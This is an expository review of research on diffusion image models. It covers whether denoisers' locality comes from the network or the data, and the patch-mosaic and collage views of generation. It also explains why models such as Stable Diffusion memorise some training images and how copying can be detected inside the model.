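### Does locality come from the network or the data?

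Lukoianov and colleagues accept that denoisers work locally but dispute that the network's architecture is the reason. A U-Net can in principle use the whole image, and transformers, whose attention has no built-in preference for nearby pixels, also generate new pictures. They measured how strongly a central output pixel depends on each input pixel in a U-Net and in a diffusion transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The regions it depended on were similar in both networks and shrank as the noise fell.

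A much simpler method also has these regions. The Wiener filter is the best denoiser that only takes weighted sums of pixel values, and it depends only on how strongly pairs of pixels vary together across the dataset. In ordinary photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated, so the filter relies on them. In centred portraits, the two eyes are correlated even though they are far apart, so the filter links them, as does a network trained on such portraits.

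To test whether the data were responsible, Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 photograph, always in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net. The network's output now depended on a W-shaped region instead of a compact patch. Since the architecture was the same, the change must have come from the pixel correlations. In the revised version of their paper, they conclude that the primary role of an architecture is to capture patterns of locality already in the data.

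They then replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with regions calculated from the dataset, so they didn't have to fit anything to a trained network. The table gives the average r² they reported between each method's images and those of a trained U-Net without attention.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Square patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
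| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Regions calculated from the data | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net, trained from a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The score of 0.30 for square patches on CIFAR-10 and Kamb and Ganguli's 0.90 measure different things, so the gap does not necessarily mean that a replication failed. Lukoianov and colleagues use a version of r² that can fall below zero and penalises errors in brightness and contrast. Kamb and Ganguli present their figures as correlations, which are unaffected by such errors. A prediction with the right pattern at half the contrast would have a squared correlation of 1 but score only 0.75 on Lukoianov and colleagues' measure.

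The Wiener filter result matters more for the mosaic theory, because the filter doesn't match patches at all, yet it came closer to the trained network than square patches did on all three datasets. A good pixel score is therefore weak evidence for patch matching. Pixel scores depend mostly on getting large areas of light and colour right, so the result doesn't prove that the filter captures fine detail better. However, Lukoianov and colleagues' own model, the best of the untrained methods, is still a kind of mosaic. It changes the shape of the pieces and drops equivariance, but it still builds each pixel as a weighted average of training pixels.

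Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither locality nor the dataset is a sufficient explanation. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated images from the same starting noise. The standard network, which shrinks the image three times, produced new and fairly realistic faces. A network that shrinks it four times, so that each output pixel depends on a wider area, mostly reproduced training images. One that shrinks it twice produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels, the parallel sets of features in each layer, made the faces blurry without changing the area each pixel depends on.

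Every network was trained on the same data, so the data can't explain why only one copied. The blurry faces also show that the size of the local area isn't the only feature of a network that matters. Both experiments make sense if the architecture limits which pixels a network can relate, and the data determine which of those relations it learns. However, Levine and Weiss used a very small dataset and judged the results by eye, so their experiment is evidence that architecture matters, but weaker evidence of how much it matters in a large model.

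### When a patch gives away its source

A patch is safe from copying only if it could have come from many training images. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, turn this into a precise condition. They consider models in which each pixel depends on some restricted information $C$ about the noisy image, such as a patch. In a dataset of $N$ images, such a model memorises when

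$$I(x_0;\,C) > \ln N$$

The left side is the mutual information, the amount that $C$ reveals about the clean image $x_0$. Picking out one image among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits. A noisy patch that supplies 8 bits reduces the candidates by a factor of 256, to about 39 images, and the pixel moves towards a weighted average of them. A patch that supplies 14 bits usually identifies a single image, and the pixel copies it.

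Larger patches carry more information about an image and noise hides it, so the largest patch that avoids memorisation shrinks as generation proceeds and the noise falls. Hunt and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off at one noise level. With patches 5 pixels wide, their formula poorly denoised both a training image and an image outside the training set. At 7 pixels it did well on both. At 15 pixels it restored the training image perfectly but failed on the other. The best patch size was therefore just below the size at which memorisation begins.

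They also extended the tests to networks with attention, choosing the patch sizes that made the formula best at denoising held-out images, without using the networks. After 30 passes through 10,000 training images, the formula's median r² was between 0.85 and 0.94 for U-Nets with self-attention and for diffusion transformers, across four datasets. After 400 passes, it had fallen to between 0.80 and 0.92. Hunt and colleagues add that the pictures look more different than these figures suggest. Locality therefore describes these networks better early in training than later on.

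The physicists Neogi and Iqbal (2026) build on the theory in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*. They accept the patch mechanism but point out that the formula is unwieldy because it sums over every patch in the training data. For the early part of generation, they replace it with a short equation in which correlations between pixels spread outwards like particles in random motion. This equation matched how the correlations grew in a toy grid and in a small network trained on MNIST, both of which are again very simple convolutional models.

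### Are text-to-image models collage machines?

Critics sometimes call image generators collage machines that cut up other people's pictures and paste the pieces together. Kamb and Ganguli's theory seems to give this description a mathematical basis. In their formula, every pixel of the output takes its value from a training image, and only the arrangement is new. They compare the result to a "patchwork quilt". The formula also predicts the pictures made by the small models they tested far better than chance would, so for those models the collage description is more than a metaphor.

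By the end of generation, though, the pieces are patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which most people wouldn't recognise as parts of a collage. A patch that small might show a bit of sky or the edge of a sleeve from any of thousands of photographs. A viewer can often tell which magazine a piece of a paper collage came from, but a patch mosaic avoids memorisation because its patches don't identify their sources.

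Hunt and colleagues trained networks on two sets of 10,000 images with no image in common, then gave them the same starting noise. Early in training, the networks produced nearly identical pictures. The patch formula also produced nearly identical pictures from the two sets. Since replacing every training image barely changed these pictures, they can't depend much on any particular image. They still depend on the collection as a whole, since both sets contained the same kind of image.

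The formula also does not imply that the networks store patches, since it only describes their output. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has fewer than six parameters for each of its training images, so it cannot hold usable pieces of all of them. It can still store parts of a few, and the copied sofas and T-shirt photographs show that it does.

Those copied objects are the best evidence for the collage view of Stable Diffusion, but the patch theory doesn't predict them. A sofa is far larger than the patches in the last steps of generation, and the theory's mosaics tend to lose coherence over distances that large. In Hunt and colleagues' terms, a sofa that keeps its exact shape looks more like memorisation of one region than like an ordinary mosaic. Neither they nor Kamb and Ganguli tested a large model with text prompts, so it is unknown whether Hunt and colleagues' condition holds in one.

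Generated pictures may well consist of parts in a looser sense. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on how neural networks learn structured data, describes diffusion models as "compositional samplers" that build new data from known, reusable parts. It supports this with experiments on trained image models and on an artificial dataset in which small features combine into larger ones. These parts can be abstract, such as the way an ear joins a head, and a model can learn them from many photographs without reproducing the pixels of any. Human artists also reuse such parts, so the description doesn't distinguish a collage from an original drawing.

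The patch theory therefore supports calling the outputs of small convolutional models mosaics, provided that the pieces are understood to be tiny and mostly untraceable to particular training images. It doesn't justify calling the outputs of Stable Diffusion or its successors collages in the ordinary sense. It also doesn't show that those outputs are free of copied material, since a single picture can combine a memorised background with a foreground that has no identifiable source.

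## Why are some images memorised and most not?

Stable Diffusion mostly copies images that occur many times in its training data with similar captions. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Imagen copied three pictures that appear only once in its data. A denoiser that fitted its data perfectly would copy every image. Real networks fit less closely and copy fewer images. How many they copy depends on duplicates, captions, the size of the dataset, the size of the network and the length of training.

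### Repeated images

Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion v1.4 had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, and 100 images is less than a millionth of that data. But the researchers searched only among the most duplicated images, so the figure is poor evidence of how few copies are enough for a model to memorise an image.

To test smaller numbers of copies, they added pictures of random noise to the training data of a small model, inserting each one between 1 and 64 times. They then compared the model's error on these pictures with its error on noise pictures it had never seen. Some of the inserted pictures reached the maximum score on this test after only two insertions, although the scores did not rise steadily with the number of copies. A low error is weaker evidence of memorisation than a generated replica, since the model may never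 generate the picture.

Carlini and colleagues also removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 and trained a new model on the rest. It reproduced 986 training images in about a million outputs, compared with 1,280 for the original model. Most of the copying in that small dataset therefore had other causes, although the researchers expect duplicates to matter more in web data.

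Even in web data, duplication alone doesn't predict copying. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) searched 8 million entries from LAION and found about 50 groups of at least 250 nearly identical images. They prompted Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 40 captions from each group. The model copied the repeated image for some groups, but only those whose captions were also similar to one another.

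Stable Diffusion v2.1, whose developers had removed near-duplicates from the training data, copied almost none of these images, but it did produce other matches. Somepalli and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts written by ordinary users through v2.1 and compared the results with about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the data. About 1.2% of the generated images had an SSCD score above 0.5. This figure is closer to the rate in everyday use than counts based on training captions are, but it is rough, because some of the matches were only plain textures or similar styles and the search could not find matches in the rest of the data.

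### Captions that work like keys

Somepalli and colleagues tested the role of captions by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v2.1, which means continuing its training on a small set of images. The sets included Imagenette, which has photographs in ten categories, and 10,000 random images from LAION. Each run took 100,000 steps with 16 images per step, so the model saw each LAION image about 160 times. They then generated 4,000 pictures and reported the SSCD score that only the top 5% exceeded.

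In one experiment, Somepalli and colleagues kept the Imagenette photographs the same and changed only the captions. Copying was lowest when every photograph had the caption "An image", higher when each had its own string of six random tokens, and highest when each had a description written by captioning software. They compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one image from the model's memory, and such a caption evidently works better if it also describes the image. Copying increased again when they trained the text encoder along with the denoiser.

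In another experiment, on the LAION images, they varied repetition and captions separately:

| Training data | SSCD score |
|---|---|
| No repeats | 0.638 |
| Some images shown five times as often, with the same caption | 0.663 |
| Some images shown five times as often, with varied captions | 0.576 |
| No repeats, 20 extra captions for each image | 0.420 |

Repeating images with the same caption raised the score slightly, while repeating them with varied captions lowered it. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that text conditioning is about as important as duplication. Captions seem to matter even more than that in these results, but the comparison is skewed because the model was already seeing every image about 160 times. Extra repeats could add less here than in a web-scale run, where a model sees most images far less often.

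Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023) also object, in *Memory Triggers*, that fine-tuning a model on images from its original training data may itself cause extra copying. They instead studied the finished v1.4 and looked for words that keep occurring with the same picture. In part of LAION, one group of near-identical images of *The Starry Night* has about 3,000 captions containing "Van Gogh". About 2,800 of these also contain "starry", but the captions otherwise differ.

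Researchers generated 500 pictures for each of several prompts. With "Van Gogh starry night", 64.6% resembled the painting closely enough to pass a cut-off that the researchers had set by hand. With "Under this starry night, my rubber wader plotted world domination", which doesn't name the painter, 35.6% still passed.

Words seem to be stronger triggers when a large share of the images captioned with them show the same few pictures. About 52% of the images captioned with both "almond" and "blossoming" are versions of Van Gogh's work, and Stable Diffusion v1.4 imitates it without his name in the prompt. For "sunflowers" the share is only 2%, and the model may need his name to imitate his work. Naseh and colleagues tested only a handful of paintings, so the pattern may not hold more generally.

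### Labels without information

A caption can help a model memorise an image without describing it. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a standard diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and generated 10,000 pictures. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The share of copies stayed at 0% throughout training when the model had no labels, but rose to more than 65% when each of the 50,000 training images had its own arbitrary label.

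These labels reveal nothing about what the photographs show. They cause copying because they divide up the dataset. For a noisy image $x_t$ with label $c$, the best possible guess at the clean image is a weighted average of only those training images that have the label:

$$\hat{x}(x_t,c)=\sum_{i:\,c_i=c}W_i(x_t)\,x^{(i)}$$

If only one photograph has the label, its weight $W_i$ is 1, so at every noise level the best guess is that photograph. The network then only has to learn which photograph goes with which label.

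Labels that several images share have a similar effect. When Gu and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with one label for all of them, about 10% of the outputs were copies. With 1,000 random labels, or five photographs per label, the share rose above 90%. Random labels also caused about as much copying as CIFAR-10's real categories, so the number of labels mattered more than their meaning. By contrast, when Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, descriptions caused more copying than random tokens. This may be because Stable Diffusion could already connect words with pictures, while Gu and colleagues trained their models from scratch.

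Reaching 65% took 12,000 passes through the data, three times this model's usual training length. No web-scale model trains on each image nearly that many times, so the figure shows how strong the effect can become but does not indicate how much Stable Diffusion copies.

### Unusual images and simple ones

Small models copy some images even without labels. Carlini and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and generated about a million images without prompts. These included copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the dataset.

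Two ready-made models trained on all of CIFAR-10 reproduced 232 and 301 different images in a million outputs. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 outputs would contain only a few copies. This is compatible with the result of Gu and colleagues, who measured the share of copies among 10,000 outputs and found 0%.

Far more images leave a trace in the model than appear in its output. Carlini and colleagues measured these traces with membership inference, or guessing whether an image was in the training data. They trained additional models, some with the image and some without, and recorded each model's error on it. They then fitted one bell curve to the errors of the models trained with the image and another to the errors of those trained without it. If the tested model's error fits the first curve better, the image was probably in its training data.

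This method recognised 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It worked best at noise levels between 50 and 300 out of 1,000, because any image is easy to denoise with less noise and hard to denoise with more.

Unusual images leave slightly stronger traces. The attack succeeded on 95.6% of the images least like their nearest neighbours and 94.1% of those most like them, a statistically reliable difference. Imagen's three copies of unusual pictures suggest a larger effect in web data, where an outlier can be much stranger than anything in CIFAR-10's ten categories.

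Some images seem to be easy for almost any network to memorise. Carlini and colleagues compared the 1,280 CIFAR-10 images that diffusion models had copied with 361 copied by a GAN, an older and quite different kind of image generator. The two sets shared 244 images, while chance would give about 10.

It is less clear what these images have in common. Somepalli and colleagues suggest that simple images are more at risk. In a model fine-tuned on 10,000 LAION images without duplicates, generated pictures tended to have higher SSCD scores when their closest training image had less detail (correlations of −0.32 and −0.29 on two measures of detail). This may partly be measurement error, since SSCD also gives high scores to unrelated pictures with plain textures.

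Membership inference has a similar problem. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, found that models have a lower error on simple images whether or not they trained on them. A low error can therefore mean only that the image is simple, so studies that don't correct for this may overstate the risk to simple images.

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested whether curvature could predict which images a model copies most. Curvature measures how sharply the model's error bends when an image changes slightly. They trained small models until the models reproduced every training image, some much more often than others. Average curvature across the training set rose as a model began to copy, but the curvature of an individual image didn't predict how often the model copied it.

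They also derived a bound on how much including an image in the training data raises the chance of generating it. The bound depends on the distance to the image's nearest neighbour, which fits the finding that outliers are more likely to be memorised. The bound doesn't explain why the model copied one image more often than another.

### Larger networks

Bigger networks usually memorise more. Carlini and colleagues trained models with between 25 million and 130 million parameters on CIFAR-10, all of which produced images of similar quality. Membership inference recognised 17.3% of the training images for the smallest model and 42.6% for the largest, while wrongly flagging 5% of other images. The increase wasn't steady, so size alone does not determine the result.

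Gu and colleagues measured capacity differently, as the largest dataset at which at least 90% of a model's outputs were copies. Making the network two and a half times as wide raised this number from a little over 1,000 images to about 5,000. Making it deeper raised the number at first, then lowered it. A deep network with 138 million parameters could memorise fewer than 2,000 images.

The type of network also affects memorisation. When trained on the same 1,000 images, one common design produced copies over 90% of the time and another about 45%. Networks can also memorise more images when the images contain less detail. Shrinking the photographs from 32 pixels on each side to 8 raised the number the network could memorise from 1,000 to about 8,000.

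### When memorisation begins

A model that makes new pictures can start to copy its training images if it is trained for long enough. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale portraits. They looked for the point in each run when the pictures became good and the later point when copies began to appear.

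For a network with 4 million parameters, the pictures became good after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies began after about 300 steps for each training image. With $n$ images, the period in which the model makes good new pictures therefore lasts about

$$300n - 100{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

| Training images | Good pictures from step | Copies from step | Steps in between |
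|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 |
| 4,000 | 100,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,100,000 |

Doubling the training data lengthens the period between good pictures and copying to twice its old length plus 100,000 steps, because copying starts later but the pictures become good at the same step as before. With fewer than about 330 images there is no such period, and the model starts to copy before its pictures are good.

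Larger datasets delay copying in proportion to their size. Bonnaire and colleagues found this even when they used the whole dataset at every step, so that after the same number of steps every model had seen each of its images equally often. The delay therefore can't be explained by models seeing each image less often in a larger dataset.

One explanation is that neural networks learn smooth functions before jagged ones. The smooth part of the score is nearly the same for any large sample of portraits and is enough to make good pictures. The jagged part, which pulls a noisy image towards particular training images, depends on the sample.

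The training of a simplified network in which only the last layer learns can be worked out exactly. Its error consists of separate parts, and a part with learning rate $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ over training time $\tau$, so it takes a time of about $1/\lambda$ to disappear. The rates fall into two groups. Once the fast parts of the error disappear, the network produces good pictures, and the time this takes doesn't depend on the number of training images $n$. The network produces copies when the slow parts disappear too, which takes a time proportional to $n$.

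Network size also affects the timing. Doubling the width halved both the training time needed to produce good pictures and the time before copying began. Networks of different sizes may therefore be at different stages after the same number of training steps, which probably accounts for part of the effect of size.

The results also suggest that longer training, rather than better picture quality, may explain one of Carlini and colleagues' findings. As a CIFAR-10 model trained and its pictures improved, the share of training images that could be identified by membership inference rose from 7% to nearly 100%. Carlini and colleagues warn that better models may be less private, but picture quality and training time rose together in that experiment. In Bonnaire and colleagues' runs, quality stopped improving well before copying began.

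*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) found the same proportional delay on CIFAR-10, using the gap between training and held-out error to mark the onset. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* reports that Stable Diffusion overfits in the same way when fine-tuned on part of LAION. The proportional rule is therefore fairly well supported for small datasets.

The multiplier of 300 does not hold for every training setup. Sule and colleagues trained on 10,240 grey portraits of the same kind and saw copying begin after about 100,000 steps, whereas the formula gives 3 million. Bonnaire and colleagues note that Adam, the optimiser used for most diffusion models, needs far fewer steps than the one in their main experiments. Their networks also had at most 16 million parameters, compared with 890 million for Stable Diffusion.

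Developers can easily miss the onset of memorisation. In Sule and colleagues' experiments on up to 4,096 ImageNet photographs, the average error on held-out images kept falling even as most of the models came to produce only copies of training images. Bonnaire and colleagues did see the held-out error rise, but they measured it at a single low noise level, where overfitting is easier to see.

### Rectified flow

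Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use rectified flow, a training method that connects noise and images by straight lines. A network sees a point on the line between noise $\epsilon$ and an image $x$, and has to predict the direction of the line:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,\epsilon+t\,x,\qquad v=x-\epsilon$$

Here $t=0$ is pure noise and $t=1$ is the image. In 2026, two groups studied where between these two points a network picks up traces of individual images, and both found the strongest traces near the middle.

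This happens because $x_t$ gives the least information about the direction $v$ at the midpoint. If a pixel has the value 0 at $t=0.5$, the image might be +1 and the noise −1, or the other way round, and these have opposite directions. When image and noise both have variance 1, the covariance between $x_t$ and $v$ is $2t-1$, which is zero at the midpoint. No linear rule helps there, so the network has to rely on what it has learned about images, including details of particular training images.

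Rao and Moyer trained a model on half of CIFAR-10 and used membership inference to tell the two halves apart. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they recognised 28% of the training images when they divided the error by the size of each image's JPEG file to correct for simple images, and 3% when they did not. They also slowed the growth of the traces, without reducing picture quality, by training less often on the middle of the line.

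Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters (2026), in *Where Flow Matching Leaks*, worked mainly with piano recordings but found the same pattern in portraits, where the peak was somewhat closer to the image than their formula predicts. They measured the gap between the errors on held-out and training examples, divided by the sum of the two. At the peak it was 0.06 for a network with 140 million parameters and 0.12 for one with 880 million, which means the error was about 13% and 27% higher, respectively, on held-out recordings than on training recordings.

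The gap grew from the start of training, while the error on held-out recordings was still falling. It was smaller for larger datasets. It was larger when training concentrated on the middle of the line, which Stable Diffusion 3's developers found improved their pictures.

Neither group counted copied images, so the results show that these models retain information about their training data but not that they reproduce it. Sesmat and colleagues trained their models without text prompts. They did not determine how strong the traces would be at the scale of Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, where larger networks would strengthen them and larger datasets would weaken them.

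### Web collections and small ones

Most images in a web-scale dataset are not memorised, for two reasons. The dataset is so large that training ends long before the network could fit the details of a typical image, and most captions share their words with thousands of others, so a prompt rarely singles out one image.

An image with 300 near-duplicates under one caption counts 300 times as much in the training loss as a single image does. For that caption, the model is in effect training on a single image, so its best guess is the same picture at every noise level. Unlike extra passes through the whole dataset, duplicates give the image more weight relative to other images.

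The same reasoning applies to the shop templates that survived in Stable Diffusion 2, because their captions and pictures both repeat a fixed part. The explanation fits the evidence well, though it rests on small experiments and on models that differ in several ways at once. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of training one large model in the millions of dollars, so it is hard to test each cause separately at full scale.

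In fine-tuning, every image can be heavily repeated, because the dataset is small and the model goes through it many times. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs from Imagenette, with captions that either all read "a picture" or named each photograph's category. They trained either the whole denoiser or a LoRA, a set of small add-on matrices that leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives the share of outputs that were copies.

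| Training images | Whole denoiser, "a picture" | Whole denoiser, category named | Large LoRA (rank 1,024), category named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 21.95% | 46.89% | 8.77% |
| 800 | 7.30% | 20.46% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 2.85% | 10.67% | 0.00% |
| 2,000 | 0.06% | 0.21% | 0.00% |

When the whole denoiser was trained, naming the category at least doubled the copying, even though there were only ten categories. A small LoRA (rank 16) produced no copies at any of these sizes. Giving each photograph its own caption would divide the data much further, and Somepalli and colleagues' results suggest that this would increase copying further.

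## What happens inside the model when it copies?

With an ordinary prompt, the seed largely determines the layout of the image, and two unrelated prompts often produce similar layouts and colours if they share a seed. A memorised prompt overrides the seed. For example, Stable Diffusion v1.4 generates the same training image from different seeds when given the caption "Here's What You Need to Know About St. Vincent's Apple Music Radio Show". The sampler goes through the same steps as for any other image, but a memorised prompt changes the model's predictions far more than an ordinary one does, starting with the first step.

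### The gap between two predictions

*Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* proposes a test for memorised prompts based on the gap between the noise predictions with and without the prompt. The test averages the size of this gap over $T$ steps:

$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\bigr\rVert_2$$

If the two predictions differ by 0.3 in one number of the latent and by 0.4 in another, and agree everywhere else, that step contributes √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The test doesn't need the training data, and it adds almost no computation because the sampler already computes both predictions.

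The researchers compared Webster's 500 memorised prompts with 2,000 others, including LAION captions, users' prompts and random strings. The table shows the share of memorised prompts that the test detected in Stable Diffusion v1 when it wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

| Pictures per prompt | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 91.2% | 98.2% |
| 32 | 95.4% | 98.8% |

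Continuing to the last step did not improve detection. The first step took 0.2 seconds for a single picture, whereas generating 16 finished pictures and checking how similar they were took about 40 seconds and detected only 52% of the memorised prompts.

A test with a 1% false-alarm rate is less useful when memorised prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were memorised, the test with one picture and ten steps would catch 944 of the 1,000 memorised prompts in a million. It would also flag about 10,000 ordinary prompts, so only about one flagged prompt in twelve would be memorised. The set of memorised prompts may also make the test look more accurate than it is. Webster found them by looking for captions with a strong effect on the first denoising step, so copies that take shape later are probably under-represented.

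Template copies have a somewhat smaller gap than exact ones, probably because the prompt fixes only part of the picture. This may explain the weaker results on Stable Diffusion v2.0, whose known memorised prompts nearly all produce template copies. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* repeated the test with other ordinary prompts. After one step, the test recognised 89.6% of the memorised prompts for v1.4 and 73.9% for v2.0. After all 50 steps, the figures were 94.8% and 90.4%.

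A large gap isn't proof of copying. Jeong and Lee measured the gap for their prompts in which a famous subject replaces an everyday object, such as the castle that replaces a coaster. It was larger than for ordinary prompts but smaller than for memorised ones. The gap therefore measures how strongly the prompt steers the picture, and this steering is strongest when the model copies.

### Why different seeds reach the same picture

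*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) gives a mathematical account of why the model arrives at one particular image, which strong steering alone doesn't explain. It follows the clean prediction $\hat{x}$, the finished latent that a noise prediction implies.

They assume that the predictions with and without the prompt both have the smallest possible expected error, and that the clean predictions can't exceed some fixed size. They also assume that the model's training loss on the memorised image-caption pair is very low, even at the highest noise level.

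At the first step the latent is pure noise and contains no information about the picture. Without a prompt, the best guess is then close to $\mu$, the average of all training latents. With the memorised prompt, the best guess is the training latent $x^*$. Guidance at scale $g$ combines them into

$$\mu+g\,(x^*-\mu)$$

If one number in the latent averages 0.1 and is 0.5 in the training image, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives a guided prediction of 0.1 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 3.1. The prediction moves from the average towards the training image's value, but goes far past it.

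The next latent is a weighted sum of the old latent and this guided prediction:

$$x_{t-1}=\gamma_t x_t+\eta_t\hat{x}_g,\qquad \gamma_t=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This is the update of DDIM, a common sampler that adds no fresh noise. The weight $\gamma_t$ is always below 1, so the influence of the starting noise shrinks at every step. If two seeds received the same guided predictions, the difference between their latents would shrink by the factor $\gamma_t$ each time and reach zero at the end. Real predictions also depend on the current latent, so they are never exactly the same. But they are very similar for a memorised prompt, while for an ordinary prompt they can differ enough to produce different pictures.

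The prediction without the prompt changes too. It never receives the caption, but from the second step on it starts from a latent that guidance has already moved towards the training image. This matters at the last step, where the error in the finished latent is

$$x_0-x^*=(\hat{x}_c-x^*)+(g-1)(\hat{x}_c-\hat{x}_\varnothing)$$

with $\hat{x}_c$ for the clean prediction with the prompt and $\hat{x}_\varnothing$ for the one without. Suppose the first is perfect and the second is still off by 0.1 in some number. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the result is off by 0.65. If both predictions match the training image, the exaggeration has nothing left to exaggerate, and the result is a clean copy.

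The theory is better as an explanation than as a guarantee. Kim and colleagues prove that, when the latent is a noisy version of the training image, the first prediction misses that image by more than a distance $r$ with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1-\bar\alpha_T}{\bar\alpha_T}\cdot\frac{L_T}{r^2}$$

where $L_T$ is the loss on the memorised pair at the highest noise level. The bound carries over to pure noise only as $\bar\alpha_T$ approaches zero, which makes the first factor grow. With $\bar\alpha_T$ at 0.005, that factor is already 199, so the loss must be tiny before the bound promises anything.

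Their measurements fit the account well. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4 to generate 20 pictures for each of 446 prompts from Webster's list. For 135 prompts, at least one picture matched the prompt's own training image with an SSCD score above 0.7. Predictions with these prompts were closer to the training image at the first step and came much closer over the next few, while for the other 311 prompts the typical distance grew. But those 311 are a poor sample of ordinary prompts, because many produce templates or copies of images with other captions.

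The overshoot can be visible in the final image. *Broken Memories* reports that copies made with PNDM, the default sampler of Stable Diffusion v1, often have broken details. PNDM bases each update on the current prediction and several earlier ones, and the oversized predictions make it unstable. DDIM produces normal-looking copies from the same prompts, but its latents also make abnormally large jumps during sampling.

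### When the gap closes

A small gap between the predictions with and without the prompt can mean that they agree on the training image or that they agree on something else. Kim and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which the prompt only raises the initial probability of the training image, for example from 0.1% to 50%. The latent then provides the same evidence to both predictions.

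| How well the training image explains the current latent, compared with other images | Probability with prompt | Probability without prompt | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times worse | 0.1% | almost 0% | 0.1 |
| Equally well | 50% | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30 times better | 97% | 3% | 94 |
| 20,000 times better | almost 100% | 95% | 5 |

As a copy forms, the evidence moves down the table, and the difference widens and then narrows. The clean predictions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 follow this pattern, and the difference peaks once, early on.

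By contrast, the gap between the noise predictions stays high throughout generation when a memorised prompt guides every step, as Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*. The two results are compatible because the same difference in predicted noise produces a smaller difference in the clean prediction as the noise falls. The conversion factor is $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$, which is 2 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.2 and 0.33 when it is 0.9.

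### Attraction basins

Removing the prompt for the first few steps can prevent the copy. Jain and colleagues let the latent develop without the prompt, then switched guidance on at different noise levels, which count down from 1,000. With the St. Vincent caption and one seed, the model still produced the training image when guidance was switched on at level 779 or earlier, but it produced a new picture when guidance was switched on one step later, at level 759.

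They describe this using attraction basins, a concept from dynamical systems theory. A latent at a given noise level lies in a training image's attraction basin if guided generation from that point has at least a chosen probability of ending within a chosen distance of the image. They compare the basin to a funnel that is wide at the start and narrows as the noise falls. An unguided latent leaves the basin at the transition point, and the gap between the noise predictions drops steeply just before this. For ordinary prompts, the gap is low and almost flat throughout.

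The transition point depends on both the prompt and the seed. In two examples from Stable Diffusion v1.4, it came at about level 800 and level 650. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned v2.1 on 10,000 LAION images, it came at about level 500 for all the latents. They offer no theory that predicts the transition point.

The definition of a basin already includes copying, so saying that the model copies because the latent is in a basin explains little. The discovery is that the basin has an exit, which a latent can pass through within one step. The simplified model above suggests why an exit exists. Without guidance, the latent starts to develop into some other picture, so it matches the training image poorly. This corresponds to the first row of the table, where the training image has a probability of only 0.1% even with the memorised prompt.

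The drop in the gap is an imperfect sign of the exit. When Jain and colleagues used the drop to time the guidance for Webster's 500 prompts, the average SSCD score fell from 0.55 to 0.30, but the top 5% of pictures still scored above 0.87.

### Sharp peaks in the probability

*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* describes copying in terms of the shape of the probability distribution the model has learned. A memorised image lies on a narrow peak, where almost any change makes it much less probable, while a picture that can vary in many ways lies in a broad, smooth region. The sharpness of the peak can be measured with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability. A large negative eigenvalue means the log-probability curves down steeply in one direction.

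One test of this used a model trained on varied pictures of a handwritten 3 and many repeats of one picture of a handwritten 9. The repeated 9 had more and larger negative eigenvalues than the 3s, even at the first step of generation. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, exact copies had the fewest eigenvalues of zero or above, partial copies had more, and ordinary pictures had the most.

This view also gives a meaning to the prediction gap. Take one number in a latent that follows a bell curve, with variance $1/a$ without the prompt and variance $1/b$ with it. If both curves have the same centre, the average squared gap between their scores is

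$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{b}$$

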